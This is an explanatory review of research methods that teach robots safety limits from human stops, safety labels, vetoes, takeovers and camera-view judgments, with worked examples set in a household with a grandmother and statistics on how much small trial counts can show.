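A family member who sees the robot heading for the grandmother can stop it before anybody looks uncomfortable. Nexi's remote had a stop button, but pressing it also switched learning off, so the robot learned nothing from being stopped. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) instead treat each stop as evidence of a danger further along the robot's path.

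A stop button is easy for a lay user to use. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, suggest that people find large red buttons more natural than scoring actions, and may therefore make fewer errors with them. But a stop is difficult to interpret, because pressing the button doesn't show which danger the person saw or how far away it was.

### From a stop to a danger

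In the set-up that Poletti and colleagues use, the robot knows the reward for its task but not the cost function c. They assume that a person who watches the robot in state s stops it with probability

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp( −α E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] )

Here π is the robot's policy, or what the person believes it to be, and c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the current step and the next two. The sum in brackets is the expected discounted cost from constrained reinforcement learning. The rest of the formula turns that sum into a probability, which is 0% if no danger lies ahead and approaches 100% as the danger grows.

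The two parameters describe how cautious the person is. A larger α makes a stop more likely at any distance from the danger. A larger γ means the person looks further ahead. The person's γ can differ from the discount factor the robot applies to its rewards.

If one unit of danger lies k steps ahead, the robot is certain to reach it, and α = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−γᵏ).

| Distance to the danger | Chance of a stop, γ = 0.8 | Chance of a stop, γ = 0.98 |
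|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 55% | 62% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 56% |
| 50 steps | almost 0% | 31% |

These are the chances at a single step. If the person with γ = 0.8 makes a fresh decision at every step from the tenth to the last, the chance that they stop the robot at least once is 97%.

Whether a person stops the robot also depends on what she expects it to do. If she thinks it will turn away half the time, the expected danger halves, and the chance that she stops it at one step falls from 55% to 33%. Someone who has often seen the robot swerve in time will therefore let it come closer, even though the place is just as dangerous.

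The robot learns the cost function from a record of the states in which somebody stopped it and a record of the behaviour that nobody stopped. It looks for costs that would make both records likely. Poletti and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this, with a sampling program that tries many possible cost functions and favours those that fit the records.

In a simplified example, the robot starts by assigning equal probability to two penalties for passing close to the grandmother's chair: 1 (dangerous) and 0.1 (nearly harmless). With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a person has a 55% chance of stopping the robot one step before the chair if passing is dangerous, and about an 8% chance if it is nearly harmless. One stop therefore raises the probability of "dangerous" from 50% to 88%. If nobody stops the robot on its next three passes, that probability falls to 45%.

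Those three passes should count only if somebody was watching. If the owner was on the phone, her silence meant nothing, yet it still cancelled the stop. The policy-shaping program in the cup experiment avoided this problem because silence left its estimate unchanged, but it also learned nothing when someone was watching and saw no reason to object.

If the program assumes the wrong level of caution for the person, it can infer the wrong location for the danger. Suppose a cautious owner with γ = 0.98 stops the robot ten steps before the chair, but the program assumes γ = 0.8. Such an early stop is unlikely at γ = 0.8, so the program will tend to place the danger closer to where the robot stopped. Stopping the robot as it approaches from several directions helps, because the paths have only the chair in common.

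The robot must also recognise the chair when approaching it from a new angle. Poletti and colleagues describe each situation by a list of features and learn a cost for each one. The features come from a neural network that has learned to predict the task reward, so they may leave out things that don't affect the reward. If the grandmother's presence doesn't change how fast a cup arrives, a hallway with her in it could have almost the same features as one without her.

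Finally, the robot searches for the policy that earns the most reward minus estimated cost. The learned danger therefore acts as a penalty, but stops are a poor guide to how large that penalty should be. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a danger of 5 units one step away leads to a stop 98% of the time, and a danger of 50 units practically always does. With only a few stops to learn from, the program can hardly distinguish the two dangers, although a 10-point shortcut would outweigh the first and not the second.

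### A simulated teacher and a hundred volunteers

Poletti and colleagues tested the learning method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. An agent moved around a flat surface with one goal and five fixed hazards. It first trained for 500 rounds to reach the goal as fast as possible, with no reason to avoid the hazards. It then interacted 100 times with a simulated teacher, who gave ten pieces of feedback each time, or about 1,000 in total.

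The resulting agent collected about five times as much reward, on average, as the best of three agents that had never been stopped. One of those three had trained for 5,500 rounds, so more practice at the task did not make up for the lack of feedback about the hazards.

The teacher in this test was a program that generated its stops from the formula above, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, and the learner used the same formula to interpret them. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can recover the hazards if people stop robots as the formula predicts, but it doesn't test whether people do so.

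Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent that had not learned to avoid hazards. Each video covered 5,000 time steps and contained at most one collision. The volunteers reported whether and when they would have stopped the agent. Their answers did not train the agent.

The researchers compared these answers with the stopping times predicted by the formula in four of the videos, keeping α at 1 and trying γ values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.7. The volunteers' median stopping time was close to at least one of the four predictions in three videos, but no prediction matched it well in the second video.

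This is modest support for the formula. Matching any of four values is easier than matching one value fixed in advance, and a home robot would have to know which value suits its owner. Naming a moment in a recording is also easier than pressing a button while a machine approaches somebody's legs.

### What one stop leaves open

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), compares how much a learner can find out from different kinds of feedback. It treats a stop as a preference for the robot to stand still for the rest of the time rather than continue along its path. In a small simulated world, the researchers gave a learner five pieces of one kind of feedback and measured the range of reward functions that still fitted. Stops left the widest range and demonstrations the narrowest. Stops were also the least informative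 kind when the amount of feedback was unlimited.

A robot learns from a stop only about what lay ahead on that path. If the owner stops it in front of the grandmother's chair, it learns nothing about the stove, which it wasn't going to pass. A person who compares two recordings, one of the robot passing the chair and one of it passing the stove, can at least indicate which is worse.

This weakness matters less than it seems for learning limits. In another test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering lava, and it learned more from randomly chosen stops than from random comparisons of paths. Although stops provide a narrow range of information, they clustered just before the lava, whereas most random pairs of paths hardly differed in whether they touched it.

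*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly lists emergency stops among the kinds of feedback that aren't enough on their own to train a reward model. Poletti and colleagues don't need the stops to train one, because their robot already has a reward for its task and uses the stops only to learn what is dangerous.

Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the learner unsure about a reward that matters in another. In the lava test, their method for choosing the most useful feedback needed stops from 12 layouts on average, or demonstrations from 5.5. A family's home has only one layout, so limits learned from stops there may not hold after a move or even a major rearrangement of the furniture.

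### Labelling what the robot has already done

People can also judge recordings of the robot between rounds of training, so nobody has to react quickly. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) developed one such method, RLSF ("Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback"), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. The evaluator watches a whole recording, the program divides it into stretches, and the evaluator labels each stretch as safe or unsafe. A stretch counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment.

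The label doesn't identify that moment, so the program first gives every moment in the stretch the same label. It then estimates how safe each situation is from all the stretches in which it occurred:

p_safe = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

The two numbers count how often the situation appeared in safe and unsafe stretches. If p_safe is below one half, the situation gets a cost of 1, and otherwise 0. In practice a neural network estimates p_safe, so the estimate also covers situations similar to those in the recordings.

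Suppose the robot passes a coat stand in ten stretches and, in eight of them, brushes against the grandmother a moment later. Brushing against her occurs only in unsafe stretches, so its p_safe is 0%. The coat stand appears in two safe stretches and eight unsafe ones, so its p_safe is 20%, and the program wrongly classes it as dangerous too.

Such errors make the robot too cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the limit under the learned costs also respects it under the true costs, if the labels are correct and cover every situation. But a robot that avoids the coat stand produces no new recordings of passing it safely, so the mistake may never be discovered. Chirra and colleagues suspect that a loop like this caused the overcautious behaviour they saw when the program kept only recent labels.

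Shorter stretches reduce the confusion but require more labels. Very long stretches can be useless early in training, when the robot behaves so badly that every one contains something unsafe.

To save the evaluator work, RLSF shows them only recordings that contain enough new situations. It groups similar situations and treats one as new if the evaluator has seen none from its group. As the robot's behaviour settles, fewer recordings qualify, so RLSF asks for feedback less often without a preset schedule.

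RLSF then keeps the learned cost within a limit fixed in advance, which is an advantage over the penalty that Poletti and colleagues use. In 7 of 11 simulated benchmark tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward from the best run of a standard method that was given the true costs. It stayed within the limit or close to it in all of them. A cost function learned with a simple simulated robot also worked for a four-legged one, without new labels. An owner who replaces a home robot might therefore be able to keep its learned limits, if both robots represent their surroundings in the same way.

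The amount of labelling would be unreasonable for a family. The evaluator had to judge between about 650 and 7,900 recordings per task, most of them 500 or 1,000 steps long. At 20 seconds each, viewing them would take between 3.6 and 44 hours. In tasks with small obstacles, the evaluator also had to label every step, because contact was too brief to find in a longer stretch. The most demanding task needed 7.9 million of these labels, or about three months of uninterrupted work at one label per second.

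A script with access to the true costs, rather than a person, supplied all the labels. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would contain more errors.

### Fewer labels and an unknown threshold

Newer work needs fewer labels. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) requires only a verdict on whether a recording was acceptable up to a certain point, and nobody has to specify a cost threshold. This suits lay users better, since a grandson can decide whether the robot's trip through the hallway was acceptable but can't express his tolerance as a number.

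Their program estimates the probability that the robot's behaviour is still acceptable and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 at every step. A harmless step has a factor close to 1. If the estimate drops to 30% of its previous value when the robot squeezes past the grandmother, that step has a factor of 0.3. The program learns the factors by comparing many accepted and rejected recordings, then converts each factor into a penalty by taking its negative natural logarithm, so a factor of 0.3 becomes a penalty of 1.2.

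Low and colleagues then require that at least 90% of the robot's trips be acceptable, which allows an average cost of 0.105 per trip. Even if every other step had zero cost, the robot could squeeze past her on at most about one trip in eleven. A household might want a much stricter limit, and would have to understand that the default permits one bad trip in ten.

With only 1,000 labelled recordings per run, the program kept its average penalty for unsafe behaviour below the benchmark's limit in all 12 simulated tasks, though some individual runs probably exceeded it. Using fewer labels reduced performance. In one walking task, for example, the simulated robot earned about a quarter less reward than with the usual 5,700.

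Low and colleagues also had a person label recordings of a simulated running robot by whether it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled recordings per run, their method avoided falls more often than RLSF did. This is evidence that a person can supply the labels, but everyone can recognise a fall, whereas relatives may disagree about what counts as crowding.

Both methods assume that people judge safety separately from everything else. But a grandson who prefers one recording to another may be considering danger, speed and spilled tea together. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses this by learning from preferences that mix several unknown aims.

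*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) gives an upper bound on how many yes-or-no judgments a program needs to find a nearly optimal policy within unknown limits. The bound's leading term grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that term by 256. A particular robot may need far fewer judgments, but the bound suggests that asking a family more questions will not provide strong guarantees.

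### Vetoes before the robot acts

A veto comes before a collision, whereas labels can teach a robot about a collision only after it has happened, even if only in simulation. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person watches a program learn and blocks catastrophic actions. The program can treat each block as strong negative feedback. But the person needs to know what the robot is about to do and have enough time to object.

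Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, built both into SPARC ("Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies"). They tested it in a new version of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game. Before every action, Sophie looks at the object or place it is going to use. The teacher has two seconds to click on something else:

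- If the teacher does nothing, Sophie carries out the action, and the program gives it a reward of 0.25.
- If the teacher chooses another action, Sophie carries out that one instead, and the program gives it a reward of 0.5.

SPARC neither rewards nor punishes the cancelled action, so it teaches what to do in a particular situation without storing a prohibition. If the teacher redirects Sophie from the oven to the table, Sophie will prefer the table when the same situation recurs. In a different situation, with other objects on the table, Sophie may suggest the oven again, and someone has to be there to object.

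Forty people took part, some students and some from the local community. Their average familiarity with machine learning was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes them closer to lay users than most participants in this field. They taught Sophie in three sessions with SPARC and three with Thomaz and Breazeal's method of rewards and hints. Half the group started with each method.

| | SPARC | Rewards and hints |
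|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time, first session of those who started with it | 9.0 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Median teaching time, their third session | 2.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Average workload for those who started with it (lower is easier) | 8.95 | 12.9 |
| Preferred by | 38 people | 2 people at most |

Participants also caused fewer failures, such as putting the spoon in the oven, when they used SPARC. By their last session with it, more than half taught the whole recipe without a failure. One of the researchers, who followed an ideal strategy, had no failures with SPARC but averaged 3.2 with rewards and hints, because that method lets Sophie act before anyone can object.

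About half the participants mentioned control when they explained their preference. Ten found rewards and hints more natural, some of them because people also learn from their mistakes. People do seem to learn this way, but that is a poor reason to let a robot practise near hazards such as a hot stove.

The comparison probably exaggerates SPARC's advantage in teaching the recipe. Both versions used a simplified program that, unlike Q-learning, did not pass rewards back to earlier steps. Senft and colleagues write that full Q-learning would have performed better. Only 12.5% of their participants succeeded with rewards and hints. Nearly all of Thomaz and Breazeal's original participants had succeeded, but they knew more about machine learning. SPARC's advantage in safety is more convincing because it comes from letting the teacher intervene before the robot acts.

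Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues' later *From Evaluating to Teaching* used SPARC with a real robot, which supported children in a learning task while one teacher supervised it. The robot had 655 possible actions, so the teacher selected them on a picture of the scene instead of from a list. After 25 sessions, or about an hour and a half of teaching, the robot acted alone with a similar mix of actions. The teacher began to trust the robot towards the end, but never trusted it fully.

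She also reported making a few mistakes. A button let her delete a mistaken example from the robot's memory, but the researchers had not planned what the robot should do if it had already acted on the mistake with a child. They suggest that it should be able to apologise. A home robot would have the same problem if it spilled tea or frightened a grandmother.

### Reaction time, workload and unseen dangers

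Stopping demands the fastest reactions. In Poletti and colleagues' simulation, a stop took effect at once and sent the agent back to its starting position, but a real robot needs room to brake. Suppose it drives at one metre per second, makes ten decisions a second and needs half a metre to stop. The person must then stop it at least five steps before contact. Someone who behaves like the simulated teacher, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, would do so in time on 81% of approaches to a danger of one unit. On the other 19%, the robot would still hit whoever was in its path, though at a lower speed.

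More caution would create other problems. With γ = 0.98, the same person would almost always stop the robot when it was still ten metres away, so it would hardly get anywhere in most homes. The robot would also have trouble learning from such stops what it had done wrong.

An announcement gives the person a fixed amount of time to respond, and the robot can stand still while it waits. But a two-second pause before every action adds a minute to a chore with 30 actions, and some actions can't wait. Senft and colleagues give the example of a car braking for an obstacle, where waiting for approval could be as dangerous as braking for no reason. They suggest different forms of approval for different actions. In a home, the robot could slow down or stop without asking but announce any movement towards a person.

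The number of clicks or presses is a misleading measure of workload. Someone with a stop button may press it only twice a day but has to watch the robot all day, and Arakawa and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect people to watch until a robot has finished learning. SPARC's teachers gave fewer commands as the robot improved, but they still had to check every suggestion. If the robot makes one suggestion every two seconds and the person overlooks 1% of them, 18 actions an hour go ahead unchecked, and the program rewards each one. Labelling recordings is the easiest method to fit into family life if there are few recordings, because it can wait until the evening.

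Dangers that nobody has seen are harder to deal with. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) shows what a limited number of stops can guarantee. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a small drone towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The program stored the situation at each stop and raised an alarm whenever a new situation was similar enough to a stored one.

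The program uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how close a situation must be to a stored one to count as "similar enough". It measures the distance from each stored situation to its nearest neighbour among the others, then chooses a distance that covers the required share of them. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 20%, it takes the 21st smallest of the 25 distances. On average, the alarm then misses at most 20% of the situations in which the person would have stopped the drone. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 stops, and at the rate of stops in the gate experiment, a person would have to watch about 440 flights to collect them.

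In a separate simulation with obstacles, where a program recorded collisions automatically, the drone crashed on 52% of its flights. Steering it back towards an earlier safe flight after an alarm reduced this to 14%. Forbidding it to enter the suspicious areas reduced the rate only to 32%, because the new paths led to crashes at the corners of the obstacles. A learned limit can push a robot into places where nobody has yet had reason to stop it. For example, a home robot that has learned to avoid the grandmother's chair may start to pass close behind her walking frame.

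The guarantee holds only if future dangers resemble the recorded ones. When all the recorded flights started in one half of the room, the alarm missed more collisions as more new flights started in the other half. Recording even a quarter of the collisions in that half kept the miss rate near its target. For a family, a few supervised trips in every room may therefore be more useful than many trips through the same hallway.

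Feldman and colleagues also suggest that when people disagree, the program can keep a separate set of stops for each person and raise an alarm if any one person's stops would trigger it. If the grandson tolerates a distance that his grandmother does not, her stops still count in full, unlike her ratings under the adjustable shield.

A veto can prevent even the first accident of its kind, because the person can recognise a danger that is missing from the robot's records. But the person has to be present and understand the announcement, and a robot's glance towards the stove doesn't show whether it will wipe the stove or switch it on. A robot could announce its actions only in situations unlike any that someone has already judged, using a novelty test like the one in RLSF. It would then ask more often after a move to a new home or when a visitor arrives. Unlike SPARC, it should wait if nobody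 answers.

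## Avoiding people: human takeovers and judgments of camera views

Stopping a robot in front of the grandmother protects her but doesn't show the robot how to get past. A person can do both by taking over with a joystick, steering the robot around her and letting go again. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used such takeovers, without a hand-written reward, to train a Unitree Go2 robot dog and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. Both learned to follow a person, but only the delivery robot learned to avoid people and obstacles.

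### How takeovers become scores

The method, PVP4Real, makes five decisions a second. Each time, the policy proposes a forward speed and a turning speed, and the supervisor either lets the robot go ahead or takes over. The program learns a score Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s, as Sophie's program did in the cake-baking game, but it never receives a reward. The supervisor's behaviour supplies the scores instead:

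- During a takeover, the program moves the score of the person's action towards +1 and the score of the robot's rejected proposal towards −1.
- When the supervisor does nothing, the program moves the score of the robot's action towards γ times the best score available in the next situation. This is the Q-learning rule with a reward of zero.

The policy learns to choose actions with high scores, through a form of reinforcement learning. It also learns to copy the person's actions directly, through imitation learning, which keeps it close to behaviour that somebody has shown it.

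Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is heading for the grandmother. When it is one metre away, the supervisor takes over and steers left. Steering left there now scores about +1 and driving ahead about −1. One decision earlier the supervisor did nothing, so driving ahead there scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and one decision before that it scores 0.81. The robot learns that it may drive towards the grandmother as long as it turns away where the supervisor did. A supervisor who is slow with the joystick therefore teaches the robot to keep a shorter distance than she intended.

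Peng and colleagues reason that actions nobody interrupts are acceptable to the supervisor. As with stop-feedback, silence means this only while she is watching.

A score of −1 also does not prohibit an action. PVP4Real has no separate constraint, and after training no other component checks the policy's actions, so the robot keeps its distance only if its neural network recognises the situation.

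### Seven minutes of supervision

The delivery robot learned in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Its policy used colour and depth images from a front camera, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. It received the five most recent images of each kind, covering one second, so it could detect movement. It had no map, no information about its position, and no separate program to detect people.

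Training took 2,000 decisions, or about seven minutes of supervision. Including hardware and computing delays, it finished within 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues do not report how many people supervised the robots or how much experience they had.

They ran 20 trials of each test and compared the policy with one that had only imitated about the same amount of human driving.

| Test in the corridor | PVP4Real | Imitation only |
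|---|---|---|
| Drive straight down the empty corridor | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Pass a static obstacle | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Pass a person who is walking around | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Stop when a person suddenly appears, then continue | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

A trial failed if the robot hit something or got stuck, and the results do not report these separately. The two failures with a walking person may therefore have been collisions, or the robot may have got stuck. A stuck robot is a nuisance for its owner, but a collision could put the grandmother in hospital.

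In the person-following task, the robot had to stay about four metres behind a person. It failed if it came within one metre, fell more than five metres behind or lost sight of them. The robot dog succeeded in all 100 trials, including 20 in which the person walked off sharply to the side, which nobody had done during training. The delivery robot succeeded in 73 of 80 trials. The visual part of this task was easier because a ready-made program found the person in the picture and gave the policy only the position and size of a box around them.

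Even a perfect policy can't avoid everyone who suddenly appears. A robot driving at one metre per second can travel up to 20 centimetres before its next decision, and then needs half a metre to brake. It can therefore hit anyone who steps out less than 70 centimetres ahead, so it has to drive more slowly near doorways.

### What a clean run can show

Twenty successful emergency stops out of twenty sounds like a perfect record, but it leaves room for a high failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

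(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 13.9%, so the robot could still fail about one time in seven. For 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%.

By the same reasoning, two failures in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, and three with up to 34%. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a 2024 guide to evaluating robots, therefore advises researchers to state the number of trials and not only a percentage, as Peng and colleagues do.

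A bound of 1% on the failure rate is still too high for a home. At 50 passes a day, the robot could fail every other day. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a year would take about 55,000 trials without a failure.

*Physical AI* (2026) also gives a bound of about 14% for 20 clean trials, provided the trials are independent and the test procedure stays fixed. Trials in one corridor may not be independent. Suppose four volunteers each walk past the robot five times, and whether it avoids someone depends entirely on that person's appearance. The 20 trials then contain only four independent results, and the bound rises to 53%. The bound also does not hold if developers keep adjusting the robot until it completes a clean run.

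A small test is more likely to detect a large difference between methods than a slight one. If PVP4Real and pure imitation were equally good at passing a walking person, a gap as wide as 18 successes to 9 would occur less than 1% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that takeovers taught the robot more than the same amount of demonstration did, at least in this corridor.

### People take over for different reasons

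PVP4Real assumes that the supervisor steers optimally and that the actions she interrupts are bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions with eight people who supervised a simulated robot in three object-handling tasks. It used a separately trained expert program to judge how good each action was.

The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as the actions that people let pass. The takeovers differed in that the robot had made little or negative progress over the preceding steps. People's corrections were also worse than both the expert program's actions and ordinary human demonstrations. A program that gives −1 to the last proposal and +1 to the correction would therefore often penalize a harmless action and reward a mediocre one.

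Nobody could get hurt in these tasks, and a supervisor who sees a robot heading for a person probably doesn't wait for its progress to stall before taking over. But in a corridor, a supervisor may take over for either reason, first to rescue a robot that is stuck facing a wall and a minute later to steer it away from somebody's legs. PVP4Real scores both takeovers in the same way. A survey also called *Physical AI* (2026) argues that protective withdrawals and demonstrations of how to recover teach different things, so records should identify the purpose of each takeover. A home robot could ask afterwards whether it had been dangerous or just slow, and it would need to learn a limit only if it had been dangerous.

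Other methods depend less on how well the person steers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a takeover starts and does not assume that the correction was nearly optimal. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the person's actions a bonus, which encourages the robot to try them without requiring exact imitation. They keep this bonus from passing back to earlier steps, where it would reward the robot for whatever made the person take over. PVP4Real's scoring has this weakness in the grandmother example, since driving towards her earns 0.9 just before the supervisor steps in.

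A takeover can also serve as a comparison between two paths. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to FlowPilot, a navigation policy for sidewalk robots that first learned from about 300 hours of human driving. When an operator later took over, the program recorded the person's path as better than the one the robot had planned. Training then made the person's type of path more likely relative to the robot's type. It did not push the policy away from the exact path the robot had planned, because that could also degrade acceptable paths nearby.

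On 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, this training reduced the share of the distance driven by the operator from 2.0% to 1.2%. That is encouraging, but operators can also take over less because they have come to trust the robot more, and the survey *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase. In a narrow passage with pedestrians, similar to a hallway at home, FlowPilot also sometimes stopped and stayed there until a person intervened.

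### Inexperienced supervisors

Lay users and experts may take over at different moments. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. In each of four recorded scenarios, participants could intervene once by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next.

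Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled or came near an obstacle. They also chose worse points and directions. In one scenario, novices and people with intermediate experience sent the robot into a narrow tunnel where it had trouble. On average, a novice's intervention did not measurably increase how much the robot explored.

For a distance limit, intervening early is fairly harmless because it teaches the robot to turn away sooner. Poor steering is worse because PVP4Real trains the robot to copy it. If a grandson steers the robot away from his grandmother and into his little sister's path, PVP4Real gives that action a score of +1.

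The robot can't correct for this by asking people how sure they are. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced supervisors 6.8 and the middle group 4.2. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help when it needed help. That would suit a robot that is stuck, but a robot that hasn't detected a person in its path wouldn't ask.

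The study had only five experienced participants and examined efficient exploration, so it offers limited evidence about protecting people. Even its novices were staff or doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, or at Monash University, and a family could well include less experienced supervisors.

### Five questions about a picture

People can also teach a robot without supervising it live. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, asked them five yes-or-no questions about recorded pictures from the robot's camera:

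1. Can the robot turn left?
2. Can it turn right?
3. Can it slow down?
4. Can it speed up?
5. Is it in immediate danger or behaving poorly?

Annotators could keep their answers from one picture to the next as they moved through a recording, and change them when, say, a pedestrian appeared.

The program converts the answers into scores for 25 possible actions, which combine five forward speeds with five turning speeds. It starts from a reference action, normally what the human driver did at that moment. If the annotator reports danger, the program uses a corrective action instead, typically a slower speed and a sharp turn. The probability of a forward speed v then falls with its distance from the reference speed v\*:

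P(v) ∝ exp( −|v − v\*| / τ )

This is a Boltzmann distribution. The *temperature*, τ, controls how quickly the probability falls, with a high temperature making all speeds almost equally likely. Turning speeds get probabilities in the same way. When the annotator indicates a direction, the program sets the temperature so that this direction receives at least 95% of the probability. An action's score is

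score = λ × P(forward speed) × P(turning speed)

where λ is 1 plus the number of "yes" answers to the first four questions. If the annotator reports danger, λ is instead −1 divided by that number.

Suppose the grandmother is standing on the right of the picture. The annotator answers that the robot can turn left and slow down, but cannot turn right or speed up, and that the robot isn't in danger. Together, the actions that both turn right and speed up then get at most 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the probability. With two "yes" answers, λ is 3. If the annotator had also reported danger, λ would have been −1/3.

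The program ranks the 25 actions by score, always with the reference action first. (Taken literally, a negative λ would reverse the order of the other 24 in a dangerous scene, and Seneviratne and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.) It then trains a neural network to give each action a reward θ that makes the ranking likely. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the actions that are left. For three actions ranked a, b, c, the probability is

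e^θₐ / (e^θₐ + e^θ_b + e^θ_c) × e^θ_b / (e^θ_b + e^θ_c)

If the network gives "slow left turn" a reward of 2, "straight on" 1 and "right turn" 0, it assigns this order a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. Training adjusts the rewards to raise this probability across all the pictures. The network bases an action's reward mainly on the part of the picture that the robot would drive through.

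The learned reward acts as a penalty rather than a constraint. To train a policy, the researchers added it to terms for the distance and direction to the goal. With their weights, getting one metre closer to the goal makes up for losing one point of learned reward.

### HALO on a real robot

The pictures came mainly from SCAND, a collection of recordings of people driving robots around a university campus in Texas. Seneviratne and colleagues annotated about 107,000 of these pictures from 25 scenes. Because almost all of the drives went well, the team recorded another 33,000 pictures with a legged robot. The new recordings included about 100 short drives that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if they had continued. A family would find it hard to collect such examples, since someone has to bring the robot close to a collision.

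The researchers then tested several methods on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot, running ten trials in each place. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision. Some of the competing methods used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Method | Uses lidar | Outdoor crosswalk with pedestrians | Pedestrians in low light | Hallway with glass walls and pedestrians |
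|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on HALO's reward | No | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Conventional planner plus HALO's reward | No | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Conventional planner | Yes | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy trained on a hand-written reward | Yes | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VANP, another learned camera policy | No | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Not reported |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers*, a 2026 paper on robot policies, lists 95% intervals for ten trials. Eight successes are compatible with a true rate between 49% and 94%, and five with a rate between 24% and 76%. The crosswalk test therefore can't show that the learned reward is better than the hand-written one. In the hallway, zero successes are compatible with a rate of at most 28%, so the gap between eight and none is convincing.

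The hallway also accounts for HALO's whole advantage over the conventional planner, because lidar failed to detect the glass. In the other two places, the planner succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and HALO's policy in 17. With the same learned reward but a different learning algorithm, the robot succeeded only one, seven and one times in ten trials at each of the three places. A robot trained on a family's answers could therefore fail to follow them even if the answers were sound.

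Seneviratne and colleagues report several failures. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view. It didn't take its own width into account, because the recordings came from robots of different sizes. A change of lighting could make it hit something it had previously avoided, and the researchers often could not tell why. In a home, the robot might swerve around a grandmother and then clip her walking frame with its rear wheel.

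### Preferences that come from a rule

Some systems that learn from preferences don't ask people for any. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, train a reward from comparisons between short stretches of a robot's movement through a crowd, and a program makes every comparison. It follows a fixed order of priority:

1. If the robot hits somebody in only one of the two stretches, the program prefers the other with a weight of 0.9.
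2. Otherwise it prefers the stretch in which the robot gets closer to its goal, with a weight of about 0.7.
3. Time spent too close to people can shift that weight by less than 0.08.

Suppose the robot squeezes past the grandmother without touching her in one stretch, and in a second it keeps its distance but ends up one centimetre further from the goal. The program still rates the first stretch as better, with a weight of at least 0.62. A person would probably choose the second.

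The word "preference" therefore describes only the form of the training data. The engineers decided what matters and in which order, as they would in a hand-written reward. A program can compare thousands of near misses consistently and at no cost per answer, and Chen and colleagues chose one partly because human annotators are subjective. But for a personal limit, the robot has to learn that subjective judgment. SPLC has no input through which the grandmother could ask for more room.

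In 500 simulated cases with six pedestrians, Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one learned from human labels. They repeated the comparison with three learning algorithms:

| Learning algorithm | Collisions, programmed rule | Collisions, human labels | Goal reached, programmed rule | Goal reached, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 5.4% | 6.8% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| CQL | 4.6% | 17.4% | 95.4% | 82.6% |
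| TD3BC | 7.4% | 7.0% | 90.6% | 62.2% |

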